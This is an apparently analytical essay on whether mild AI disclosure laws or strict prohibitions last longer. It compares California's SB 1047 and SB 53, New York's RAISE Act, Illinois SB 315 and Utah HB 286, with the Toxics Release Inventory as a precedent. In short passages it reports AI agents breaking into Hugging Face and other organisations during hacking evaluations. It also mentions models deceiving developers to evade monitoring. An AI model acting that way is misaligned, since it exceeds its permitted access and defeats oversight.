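# Stringency and durability in the design of AI safeguards

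## The choice between a strict rule and a lasting one

AI safety laws differ in how much they demand of developers. The mildest require disclosure. A transparency reporting law requires a developer to publish how it assesses and manages the risks of its models, and an incident disclosure law requires it to report serious safety failures to an authority within a set time. The strictest laws prohibit certain actions, such as releasing a model that has failed a safety test. People who want more safeguards disagree about which kind of law to pursue first, and much of the disagreement is more about politics than technology. A mild law is usually easier to pass and may be easier to keep. It is unclear whether passing one helps or hinders the passage of a strict law later, but other fields of regulation have decades of relevant experience.

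An advocate at a US state legislature may have enough money, staff and goodwill to carry only one bill through a session. She could back a bill that makes frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models) publish their safety policies and report incidents, or one that forbids them to release a model until they have shown that it is safe. Most bills fail whatever their content. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 bills on AI in 2025 and enacted almost 150. The disclosure bill probably has the better chance of passing, but legislators may then feel that they have dealt with the subject. The prohibition, if it passed, would give the companies a strong reason to seek its repeal the next year.

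### Stringency and durability

Stringency is how much a rule forces the regulated party to change what it would otherwise do. A disclosure law that requires companies to publish a safety policy changes almost nothing for a company that already publishes one, but a rival that publishes nothing may have to build a whole process. Stringency can also change without an amendment. If companies that used to publish voluntarily would now prefer to stop, the same law becomes more stringent because it forces them to continue.

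Durability is how likely a rule is to remain in force and be enforced for a given number of years. Formal repeal is the most visible way for a rule to end. Patashnik and Zelizer describe two others in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, a 2013 article on why some American reforms fail to take hold. New officeholders can deprive a programme of resources, or pass later laws that leave the earlier one without effect.

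Stringency and durability often conflict because of how a rule's costs and benefits are distributed. Suppose a rule costs each of five companies $100 million a year and gives each of 300 million residents a benefit worth $10. The rule looks worthwhile, since its benefits total $3 billion and its costs $500 million. But each company loses enough to justify hiring lobbyists, while hardly any residents will write to a senator over $10. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, the political scientist Eric Patashnik described this pattern of diffuse beneficiaries and a group with large, short-term losses per head as a warning sign that a policy will run into trouble.

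Safety rules also struggle to win support because their benefit consists of accidents that do not happen. Patashnik notes that public health regulations that slightly reduce the spread of disease may bring a very large social gain, yet it is hard to build a broad coalition around them because people cannot see that gain in their daily lives. The problem is worse when costs come before benefits. The Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance reform of 2010, imposed visible costs early, while some of its main benefits arrived only after three or four years. The law survived, as did its popular protection for people with existing illnesses, but it lost three of its most demanding provisions: the requirement that individuals buy insurance, the tax on expensive health plans, and the board for controlling Medicare payments.

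A strict rule can still last, but it needs supporters who have more than ten dollars at stake. The question is then where those supporters come from.

### How a policy changes its own politics

Part of the answer lies in what political scientists call policy feedback, the effect of a policy, once in force, on the later politics of that policy. Accounts of it usually start with E. E. Schattschneider's remark, in a 1935 book on American tariffs, that "new policies create a new politics". For decades afterwards, other political scientists still treated laws mainly as the result of political struggle. Pierson (1993), in *When Effect Becomes Cause*, reviewed newer studies that also treated laws as a cause of that struggle, and sorted the effects into two broad kinds. A policy distributes resources and incentives, which change who organises and how strongly. It also provides information, from which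 officials and the public draw lessons about what government can do.

A law can lead the people who benefit from it to organise. After Congress made pensions for Civil War veterans more generous, the veterans organised to demand further improvements. The American Association of Retired Persons sold insurance to fill gaps in public health cover for the elderly, which attracted members and helped it become an unusually powerful lobby. In both cases, much of the pressure group formed after the law passed. The people and organisations that gain from a rule and will work to keep it are its constituency, and a rule may have almost no constituency when it passes.

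Pensions give money to people who know they are getting it. The reforms Patashnik studied in *Reforms at Risk* (2008) are a closer parallel to AI safeguards. Kelman's *How to sustain reforms* (2008) describes these as reforms for the general public, without powerful interest groups behind them and often with powerful ones against them. Patashnik's cases include tax reform, airline deregulation, emissions trading and farm subsidies. He concluded that the reforms that last break up the existing policy subsystem, the settled circle of agencies, legislators and lobbies that runs a field, and rearrange the politics around it. In the Niskanen Center interview, he said more concretely that durable laws build coalitions with a stake in them, prompt people or firms to make investments that are hard to reverse, and tend to divide their opponents. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 shows what can happen without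 these conditions. It closed loopholes in the name of a simpler and more neutral tax code, but within a few years George H. W. Bush, who had been vice-president when it passed, was pushing as president for new ones.

Feedback can also work against a policy. Political scientists call a policy self-undermining when its own effects make a major change of course more likely. Organised groups may discover losses they did not foresee when they let the law pass. Politicians may find they can win votes by dramatising what the law takes from people. Or experts may develop alternatives that make the existing approach look poor. Stringent rules seem especially likely to drive the people who lose from them to organise. Pierson cites David Vogel's account of the US regulatory statutes of the early 1970s, which applied across many industries at once. Executives who had thought of themselves as steelmakers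 or grocers saw that they had a common interest, and they founded or revived lobbies that represented business as a whole.

A policy with a bad reputation can also hurt other proposals. Reformers in the early twentieth century saw Civil War pensions as a scandal of political patronage, and that view helped hold back federal social spending until the New Deal. An AI law that becomes known for pointless paperwork, or for blocking harmless products, could similarly make later AI laws harder to pass.

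Feedback theory explains past events better than it forecasts new ones. Pierson complained in 1993 that researchers had plenty of persuasive examples of feedback but little idea how common it was or when to expect it. Twenty years later, Patashnik and Zelizer still described policies' capacity to remake politics as "contingent, conditional, and contested". Pierson did conjecture, in a point relevant to new technologies, that feedback should matter most where interest groups are not yet well established, because a small early advantage tends to reinforce itself.

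### Who would defend a disclosure duty

A disclosure law pays no one directly, so its supporters have to come from the people it gives work to. One example is a law that requires frontier developers to publish a yearly risk report and notify a state office of serious incidents.

Each company first has to assign people to write the reports. They set up procedures and learn what the regulator accepts, and over time their jobs come to depend on the reporting requirement. They know the law well but are weak defenders of it, since they answer to executives who may want it repealed. Their influence is mostly inside the company, where they can tell those executives that compliance has become routine and that fighting for repeal would cost more than it saved.

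Outside auditors have a clearer interest in defending the rule, because it brings them revenue. But a rule that only requires developers to publish their safety rules creates little demand for audits. Either the legislature has to require independent audits, or investors and customers have to start asking for them. In an independent audit, an outside party checks whether the developer follows its published safety rules or the law. Including an audit requirement in the law can therefore determine whether auditors have a reason to defend it.

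Journalists and researchers get facts from the reports. If the reports follow a common format, a reporter can use them to rank companies and an academic can build a dataset, so both would lose something if the reports stopped. Neither would miss reports that contained only generalities. Journalists and researchers have little money for lobbying, but they can make repeal embarrassing.

The office that receives the incident notices may matter more than any of these. It has a budget line and officials with a reason to show that their work is useful. Theda Skocpol, whose history of American social policy Pierson reviews, argued that carrying out a policy expands what the state can do next. The kind of capacity also matters. In the Depression of the 1930s, Sweden already had agencies that ran public works, which helped it move to a programme of job creation. Britain had unemployment insurance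 offices, which were far better suited to paying more benefits than to creating jobs. By the same reasoning, an office whose engineers investigate incidents is a more plausible base for a later licensing system than one whose clerks only file the notices.

The last group is the companies that have already paid to comply. Much of the cost is in setting up, so repeal would save them less once they have paid it. They may also want the law to bind competitors who have not yet spent the money, and they may prefer one known format to several. Pierson takes from the economist Brian Arthur a list of conditions that make an early choice hard to leave: high set-up costs, gains from learning, gains from doing what others do, and expectations that others will stay with the same option. A disclosure standard could meet all of them, but only weakly, since writing a report costs little compared with building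 a power station or paying into a pension for forty years.

Patashnik regards hard-to-reverse investments as a support for lasting reform. Companies make larger investments of this kind under a demanding rule, if it survives long enough, which complicates the case for favouring a modest bill on grounds of durability. A disclosure law may last mainly because few people object to it, without having defenders, and so has less protection when someone does begin to object.

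### The ratchet and the lock-in

Suppose that the disclosure bill passes and survives. From that point advocates make two opposite predictions.

Some expect a ratchet, in which each rule makes the next, stricter one easier to adopt and harder to undo. On this view, published reports reveal problems that outsiders could not previously document, and officials learn enough to draft a stricter rule that works. Auditors favor rules that require more auditing, and companies that already have compliance systems find the second step cheaper than the first. EconoFact (2021), in a memo on policy feedback, argues more generally that because policymakers often have to take smaller steps than they would like, they should choose ones that build support for keeping the policy and perhaps expanding it.

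Others expect lock-in, in which a weak rule persists and makes a stricter one harder to adopt. (Pierson uses the word more broadly, for any policy, weak or strong, that has become hard to abandon.) On this view, once a weak rule passes, legislators can point to it when voters ask what they have done about AI. Public worry subsides, and companies oppose anything more expensive by citing the existing law as proof that the field already has rules. The rule does gain a constituency, but that constituency wants to keep it as it is.

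*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) calls the worry "legitimacy before protection", meaning that inventories and public plans may build trust in a government's use of AI before anyone affected has a binding way to challenge it. The paper presents this as a risk to be tested, and its opening example is suggestive at most. In December 2020 the US government told its agencies to list their own uses of AI. A 2024 memorandum added notice to affected people, a right to opt out, human review and appeal. Its replacement in April 2025 kept the lists, human oversight and appeal, but dropped notice and the opt-out. So the duty to keep a record outlasted two of the stricter protections, but others lasted too. The case also concerns agencies' own conduct, where no company had profits to defend.

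The survival of a disclosure law cannot settle the dispute, because both sides predict it. Some sponsors of Medicare, the US health programme for the elderly, hoped it would lead to cover for other groups. It has been durable and popular for decades, but that extension did not follow. It would be evidence of a ratchet if a stricter rule followed and its drafters relied on the disclosed data or on officials put in place by the first law, or if auditors and compliant companies supported the stricter proposal. If those groups instead cited the existing law as a reason to vote against the proposal, that would suggest lock-in.

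When a stricter law follows a disaster, the disaster alone might have produced it, even if a disclosure rule came first. The best evidence would come from comparing places that faced the same shock with and without a disclosure rule. Pierson insists on comparison for a related reason. Lock-in tends to remove an issue from politics, so its main sign is the absence of a fight, which a single case history will not show. He compares the United States with Britain in the 1980s. American workers' contributions were already paying for the previous generation's retirement, so a switch to private pensions would have made them pay twice, once for their parents and once for themselves. Britain's earnings-related scheme was too new to create an obstacle on that scale, and Margaret Thatcher's government shifted much of the country's pension provision to the private sector, while Ronald Reagan's could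 not.

### Legal form

The kind of legal instrument that contains a rule partly determines how long the rule has to gain defenders. In the United States, an executive order is the quickest to make and to lose, because a president can issue or revoke one with a signature. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

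An agency rule takes longer to issue and to withdraw, because the agency normally has to publish a proposal, consider comments and give reasons each time. Courts can strike down a rule that exceeds the agency's powers or a withdrawal that lacks good reasons. For a limited period after an agency issues a rule, Congress can bypass the agency's procedure and cancel the rule with simple majorities and the president's signature. The agency may not then reissue it in substantially the same form without new legislation.

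Congress can repeal a federal statute only if both chambers agree and the president signs, or if two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. Most bills also need 60 of 100 votes to end debate in the Senate. The obstacles that make a strict statute hard to pass also protect it from repeal, though they do not guarantee funding or willing enforcement. Some drafters try to control what happens later by including special procedures or requirements that tighten on a schedule. Patashnik and Zelizer doubt that this achieves much, because the losing side usually gets some of its own preferences into the law and later officeholders can nullify choices that the drafters thought permanent.

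Treaties are among the slowest instruments to negotiate, and they bind governments, which then need domestic law to bind companies. A country can usually leave by giving notice under the treaty's terms, and US presidents have done so without a Senate vote. But the other parties remain bound and may object or retaliate.

The advocate at the state capitol is working with a state statute, like the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. The legislature that passed such a law can repeal it, and Congress can in effect do the same by passing a federal law that overrides it. Companies that lose in the state capital can take their case to Washington. Patashnik thinks new laws are most at risk in their first decade, before they have had time to build a constituency, and during those years either legislature could end a state law.

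## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

California first tried a strict bill, SB 1047, which Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced in February 2024. It applied to AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and $100 million worth of computing power to train. The version that both chambers passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have forbidden a developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack or from a model acting largely on its own, or something comparably grave.

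The bill would also have required developers, before training a model, to have a way to shut it down completely and a written safety protocol detailed enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. Auditors would have examined compliance every year from January 2026. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify their customers and ask whether they meant to train a covered model. The attorney general could have sued over violations that caused harm or threatened public safety, with penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training computation for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones.

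### The veto and what SB 53 left out

Bustamante records that the Senate first approved the bill by 32 votes to 1. In August, Wiener took advice from industry and removed a proposed state regulator and a penalty for perjury. The bill then passed the Assembly by 48 to 16 and the Senate again by 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". The same day, he announced that leading experts would help the state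 with its next steps (*Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, Los Angeles Times, 2024).

Those experts published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes transparency as the report's central theme, along with third-party testing and whistleblower protection. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, included key elements of the report, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

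SB 53 contains no ban on releasing dangerous models, no shutdown requirement, no duties for computing clusters and no board to oversee the field. It also has no audit requirement. CSIS found that legislators added one in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. The drafts in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that the audits would not have started until 2030 and would have checked whether a developer had substantially followed its own safety protocol.

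The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), puts its main duties on "large frontier developers", meaning companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Each must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, and about every three months it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. The legislature found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that their reporting was uneven.

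For those companies, the stringency of SB 53 comes mostly from the requirement that they now "comply with" the frameworks they publish. They also may not make materially false statements about whether they do. A developer can still lower its own standards if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

Newsom's stated reasons for the veto do not explain well why he accepted SB 53. The new law kept the computing threshold he had criticised and limited its main duties to the richest companies, so it did nothing about small but dangerous models. The main change from SB 1047 was that the law demanded less. The legislature, which passed both bills, seems to have cared less about this difference. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) gives the final Senate vote as 29 to 8, almost the same margin as for SB 1047.

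### New York's negotiations

New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after months of negotiation that removed some of its provisions. An early version required third-party checks, but CSIS says these met fierce opposition and were not in the text Hochul signed. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, attributes the removal of the audit requirement to heavy industry influence. The bill also lost its whistleblower protections.

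A later amendment, S.8828, brought the act close to California's law, with the same revenue threshold and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. An earlier draft also covered some "distilled" models, which are smaller models trained on a larger model's outputs, if developers spent at least $5 million on computing. CSIS thinks legislators had the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in mind and later realized that the wording would miss cheap, capable models made in other ways.

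New York's law is still stricter than California's in some ways. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, where California allows 15 days, and repeat violations can cost $3 million. Large developers must also register with the state and help pay for administering the law, which gives the responsible office a source of funding that California's office does not have under SB 53.

### Illinois restores the audit

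Illinois's SB 315 uses the shared text and adds an audit requirement. In May 2026 the state Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a guide to the act by the law firm Morrison Foerster, each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. The auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor unredacted documents, publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

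The table sets the three laws beside the vetoed bill.

| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, amended) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Annual revenue at which the main duties apply | No revenue test | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
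| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Independent audit | Yearly from January 2026 | None | None | Yearly from January 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
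| Start | Never took effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits 1 January 2028 |

The penalties are small relative to the revenue of the companies covered. According to BillTrack50 (2025), the maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer. Reputation probably matters more to such a company than the fine does, so what it has to publish is important.

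All three laws will cover more companies without amendment, because the training threshold is fixed at 10^26 operations and developers use more computing power each year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that only a handful of models exceeded that threshold in mid-2026, while analysts projected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

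### California's register of auditors

In September 2026 Newsom signed two bills on auditing. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how outside organisations can assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The version of SB 813 before the Assembly that July set up a commission to write a minimum standard for complying with state law and a higher one for going beyond it. That version attached no liability to missing either standard, but a court could treat an audit as relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm. In an earlier draft of AB 1405, analysed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*, the register applied to audits required by another statute. As the committees described them, neither bill required a frontier developer to hire an auditor.

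The way earlier audit proposals failed explains the choice to regulate AI auditors before creating any demand for them. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) lists these failures. SB 53 lost its audit clause, as did a law on companion chatbots and a bill on bias in health care. Newsom vetoed a bill on chatbots for children that had once included audits. When the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups opposed AB 1405, they argued that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent", with no common standards, no licensing and too few people.

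Legislators then began creating what the trade groups had said was missing. If the register and the commission work, that objection will carry less weight the next time someone proposes mandatory audits in California. But they could take years to produce standards, and opponents could ask the legislature to wait for the standards. TechNet, one of the trade groups, was already warning that SB 813 could duplicate the audit rules under negotiation in other California bills.

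### What the first filings have shown

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It exempts incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use, and whistleblower reports from the state's public records law, so outsiders cannot request them to find out how many reports there have been or what they described.

The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts, but the law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring is the only kind of incident that counts without actual harm, and the deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke it.

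An attack in July 2026 shows how much the duty to report can leave out. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, later reported that about 700 agents took part. Nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion, so a duty to report would have depended on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI in the statute's sense. The public first learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

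The published frameworks are easier to use, and researchers have begun to scrutinize them. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights complained in July 2026 that several companies' frameworks contained commitments too vague to audit, such as a statement that the company "may" seek outside expert input. Companies can use the frameworks too, and the law firm Morrison Foerster advises developers to begin their Illinois compliance with the documents they prepared for California and New York.

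Legislators seem to have used the filings less. The Assembly committee's 23-page analysis of SB 813, written six months after SB 53 took effect, draws its examples from airline booking software, a criminal sentencing algorithm and Twitter's image cropping. It quotes Anthropic at length on the need for testing but cites no framework, transparency report or incident report filed under SB 53.

### Whether the sequence was a ratchet

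California required disclosure, New York then set a shorter reporting deadline, and Illinois then added audits. On paper, each law was stricter than the last, but the stricter laws might have passed without the milder ones.

The Illinois text is the best evidence that the earlier laws helped. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* finds that SB 315 closely tracks California's and New York's definitions, thresholds and structure. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom's signing statement presented the law as a blueprint for other states. Illinois legislators did not have to argue again about what a frontier model was or which companies to cover. Most of the bill was familiar to developers that already complied in California, and the audit was the main new requirement.

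A comparison with Michigan also suggests that the common text made the Illinois audit requirement easier to pass. Michigan's HB 4668 requires audits too, but it defines the companies it covers in its own terms, by their spending on computing. CSIS describes that bill as far from final approval. The comparison is weak evidence, since the two states differ in much besides the wording of their bills.

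SB 315 also divided the industry. NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, arguing that certified auditors and agreed methods did not yet exist. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI called it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country" and, on the day of the House vote, released a governance framework designed to fit all three states' requirements. From Patashnik's work on lasting reforms, one would expect a split between companies that have adapted to a rule and companies that have not. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had much experience of complying with these laws when they endorsed the bill, because SB 53 had been in force for less than five months and New York's act had not yet taken effect.

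There is also reason to doubt that disclosure led to the audit, because proposals for audits are older than SB 53. SB 1047 in 2024, a draft of SB 53 and an early version of the RAISE Act all included audits, and each time a governor or the negotiators removed them. Illinois adopted the requirement that California and New York had dropped, two years after SB 1047 would have started the first audits.

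Illinois restored only part of SB 1047's audit requirement. Auditors under SB 1047 would have checked compliance with its whole safety section, including the duty to take reasonable care and the ban on unreasonably dangerous releases. Illinois auditors will check whether a company has a framework that covers the required topics and whether the company follows it. They need not judge whether the framework is good enough, so a company that promises little will find it easy to pass. NYU Stern's centre supports the law but calls the audit "relatively modest", though it adds that experts do not agree on safety benchmarks that an auditor could apply instead. The other parts of SB 1047 have not returned, and CSIS found no shutdown requirement in any of the newer state bills it examined.

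OpenAI's support could also be self-interested. A company that expects Congress to legislate eventually may want mild state laws for Congress to copy, and cooperating with the states would give it more say over the federal text. OpenAI has said that the three states "are beginning to create a de facto national framework". If this was its motive, its endorsement is little evidence of whether it would accept a stricter law. A company with this plan might be expected to resist one provision of SB 315. The bill lets a developer comply by following equivalent federal rules, but only if those rules also require independent audits, which Wilson Sonsini notes is more than California or New York requires. OpenAI backed the bill anyway, perhaps because a federal law that overrode the states would remove the condition.

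Anthropic has gone further in public. In 2024 it argued that third-party testing would probably become a legal requirement, but that governments and companies should first develop the tests by trial and error. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it was time to go "beyond transparency" and called for a regulator, modelled on the aviation regulator, that could block or reverse the release of models that fail safety tests. That would be stricter than anything in SB 1047. This change is hard to attribute to SB 53, because Amodei's stated reason was that once-abstract risks were now "clearly here".

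Advances in AI are the main rival explanation for the whole sequence. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. According to CSIS, this led even the Trump administration, which generally opposed AI regulation, to consider reviewing models before release. Both chambers of the Illinois legislature voted on audits a few weeks later, in May. Mythos could explain their votes, but the dates alone don't show whether they would have voted the same way without it. The hacking incidents of July 2026 came too late to explain the Illinois law, which Pritzker signed five days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

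The July incidents are harder to rule out as an influence on California's September bills, at least on AB 1405. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) shows that AB 1405 passed the Assembly in June 2025 and stalled in a Senate committee that August. It was still there on 1 July 2026. It became law within the next three months, during which Hugging Face disclosed that it had been attacked and Anthropic admitted that its models had breached three organisations during tests. SB 813 already had more support before the incidents, when the Senate passed it by 31 votes to 7. But its author, Jerry McNerney, welcomed the signing by pointing to that week's news about the dangers of AI agents, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

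Illinois also had some influence on California. The Assembly committee described SB 315 in detail and argued that the lack of an audit requirement was becoming more significant as other states and the industry came to support one. California legislators do not appear to have treated SB 53 as final, which is evidence against lock-in, at least over a single year.

The evidence supports at most a weak ratchet. The earlier laws gave Illinois a text to build on and made its audit requirement easier to add. They had not yet produced the data, experienced officials or auditing firms that would by themselves create pressure for a stricter law. Auditing firms may be the first of these to emerge, because Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire one from 2028.

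### Utah's disclosure bill

Utah's HB 286, by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, did not become law even though its requirements were modest. It used the same thresholds as California. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), it would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents to a state office within 15 days. Those with popular chatbots that children might use would also have had to publish a child protection plan, and whistleblowers could have sued. The bill did not require audits or give the state power to stop a release.

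A House committee approved HB 286 without dissent. Then, on 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to the Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate.

The word "unfixable" suggests that the White House objected to having any state law on the subject, an objection Fiefia could not have met by asking less of developers. The letter probably carried more weight in Utah, where Republicans control the legislature, than it would have in the three states that passed their laws under Democratic governors. The Illinois bill had a longer list of duties and an audit, yet it passed the House with no votes against. Who opposes a bill, and how much legislators depend on them, may affect its chances more than whether it is mild or somewhat stricter.

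In June, after the defeat, Fiefia won the Republican primary for a state Senate seat against the sitting senator, Dan McCay, with 69.5 percent of the vote.

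## The US Toxics Release Inventory: a disclosure rule that found defenders

The frontier AI laws are too new to show whether a disclosure duty gains defenders. An older US law on toxic chemicals is a better test, because companies had been filing public reports under it for almost twenty years when the federal government tried to loosen it.

The law followed a disaster in Bhopal, India, where methyl isocyanate, a chemical used to make pesticides, leaked from a Union Carbide plant in December 1984 and killed about 4,000 people. According to *Toxic Chemical Releases* (2007), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, Americans learned a month later that the same chemical had leaked at least 28 times from a similar Union Carbide plant in Institute, West Virginia. In 1985 another leak there sent dozens of people to hospital.

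Congress was then renewing Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up toxic dumps. The House bill already required disclosure of emissions of about 400 extremely toxic chemicals. Bob Edgar, a Democrat from Pennsylvania, proposed extending the requirement to routine emissions that harm health over many years. John Dingell, a Democrat from Michigan, predicted that this would cover the neighbourhood hairdresser, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *The House*. Edgar's amendment passed 212 to 211, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *1985 Scorecard Vote*. The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act became law as part of the Superfund package on 17 October 1986.

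The act requires a factory that makes or uses more than a set amount of a listed chemical to report each year how much of it went into the air, water and soil. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must publish the reports in a database, the Toxics Release Inventory. In 2005, 23,461 facilities filed nearly 90,000 forms. The act sets no limit on releases, so a factory can comply even if its releases grow every year.

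### Who came to use the data

Labour unions were among the first groups to ask for this information, and they later used it to press for safer workplaces. OMB Watch, a Washington group that campaigned for open government, started an online service in 1989 that let anyone look up environmental data, including the inventory. Investment firms used the figures to advise clients who wanted to own cleaner companies. The Internal Revenue Service used them to find companies that owed a tax on ozone-depleting chemicals. Some of the reporting companies used them too, including DuPont, which advertised its falling emissions.

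State governments probably had the most at stake. GAO surveyed officials in all 50 states and the District of Columbia and found that 41 used the data for some kind of enforcement. Ohio, for example, compared the reports with factories' air and water permits to decide where to send inspectors. Fourteen states charged fees to reporting factories, and 11 of them spent the money on their inventory programmes. Some based the fee on which federal form a factory filed, so a change to the forms could reduce a state agency's income.

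### The 2006 loosening and its reversal

A factory normally had to file a detailed form for each chemical, giving the amounts released. Since 1995 the EPA had accepted a short form without amounts if the factory released or managed no more than 500 pounds of the chemical in a year. Factories could not use the short form for mercury, lead and other poisons that build up in the body. In October 2005 the EPA proposed to raise the limit to 5,000 pounds and to allow the short form for most of those poisons if none escaped into the environment. It also told Congress that it was considering requiring reports every other year instead of every year.

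Much of the pressure for this came from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews regulations. The EPA's own working group had dropped the 5,000-pound option because of its effect on the data. GAO found that senior EPA managers brought it back after OMB said it preferred that option, and that the agency's other departments never had a chance to comment. The officials who ran the inventory were poor defenders of it because they worked for the people who wanted it loosened.

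The EPA had a reasonable case for the change. It estimated that the detailed forms would still cover more than 99 percent of the pounds released nationally. The agency said in its *Toxics Release Inventory Burden Reduction Final Rule* (2006) that it wanted to cut paperwork and encourage companies to recycle or treat waste instead of releasing it. A company might reduce its releases to qualify for the short form. Thomas Sullivan, the government's advocate for small businesses, strongly supported the rule in his testimony to Congress.

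But people who live near a factory care about that factory's releases, whatever its share of the national total. GAO calculated that under the final rule more than 3,500 facilities could stop publishing any amounts, and about 22,000 of nearly 79,000 detailed forms could disappear. Industry was expected to save about $6 million a year, an estimate GAO thought was too high.

*Against the Public's Will*, a report for OMB Watch (Moulton, Northouse and colleagues, 2006), counted comments to the EPA from 122,420 people and organisations, only 34 of whom supported any of the proposals. Mass campaigns produced 117,137 of the comments, and OMB Watch was itself a campaigner with a database to protect, so the total is weaker evidence of who had come to depend on the inventory than the comments from organisations, officials and professionals.

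| Group | Opposed | Supported at least one proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Public interest organisations | 302 | 0 |
| Government agencies and officials | 196 | 3 |
| Public health organisations and professionals | 66 | 0 |
| Researchers | 48 | 0 |
| Labour organisations | 46 | 0 |
| Investors | 21 | 0 |
| Religious organisations and leaders | 8 | 0 |
| Companies and industry associations | 8 | 29 |

Many of these groups explained what they would lose. Minnesota's pollution agency said that lower fee income would hurt its technical help programme for companies. Maine expected to lose almost 70 percent of its data, according to the Center for Effective Government. The attorneys general of twelve states filed joint objections (State Attorneys General, 2006).

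The opponents won some concessions. The EPA dropped its plan for reporting every other year and raised the limit to 2,000 pounds instead of 5,000. The House had voted to deny the agency money for the change, and two senators from New Jersey had blocked one of its nominees in protest, but the EPA still issued the rule on 22 December 2006.

The states then sued, and thirteen eventually joined the case. Their complaint, which the Arizona Attorney General (2018) posted online, called the rule unlawful and quoted the EPA's own statement, from the day the agency adopted the rule, that the data were "of paramount importance to environmental protection". ISHN's *EPA petitioned to increase access to Toxic Release Inventory* reported that another 238 organisations urged the EPA to settle the case and withdraw the rule.

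Congress ended the dispute before the court did, by restoring the old limits in a large spending act of 11 March 2009. EPA (2009) put them back into its regulations on 27 April, effective immediately. The looser rule had applied to releases in 2006 and 2007, and facilities that chose the short form over the detailed one in those years left gaps in the public record.

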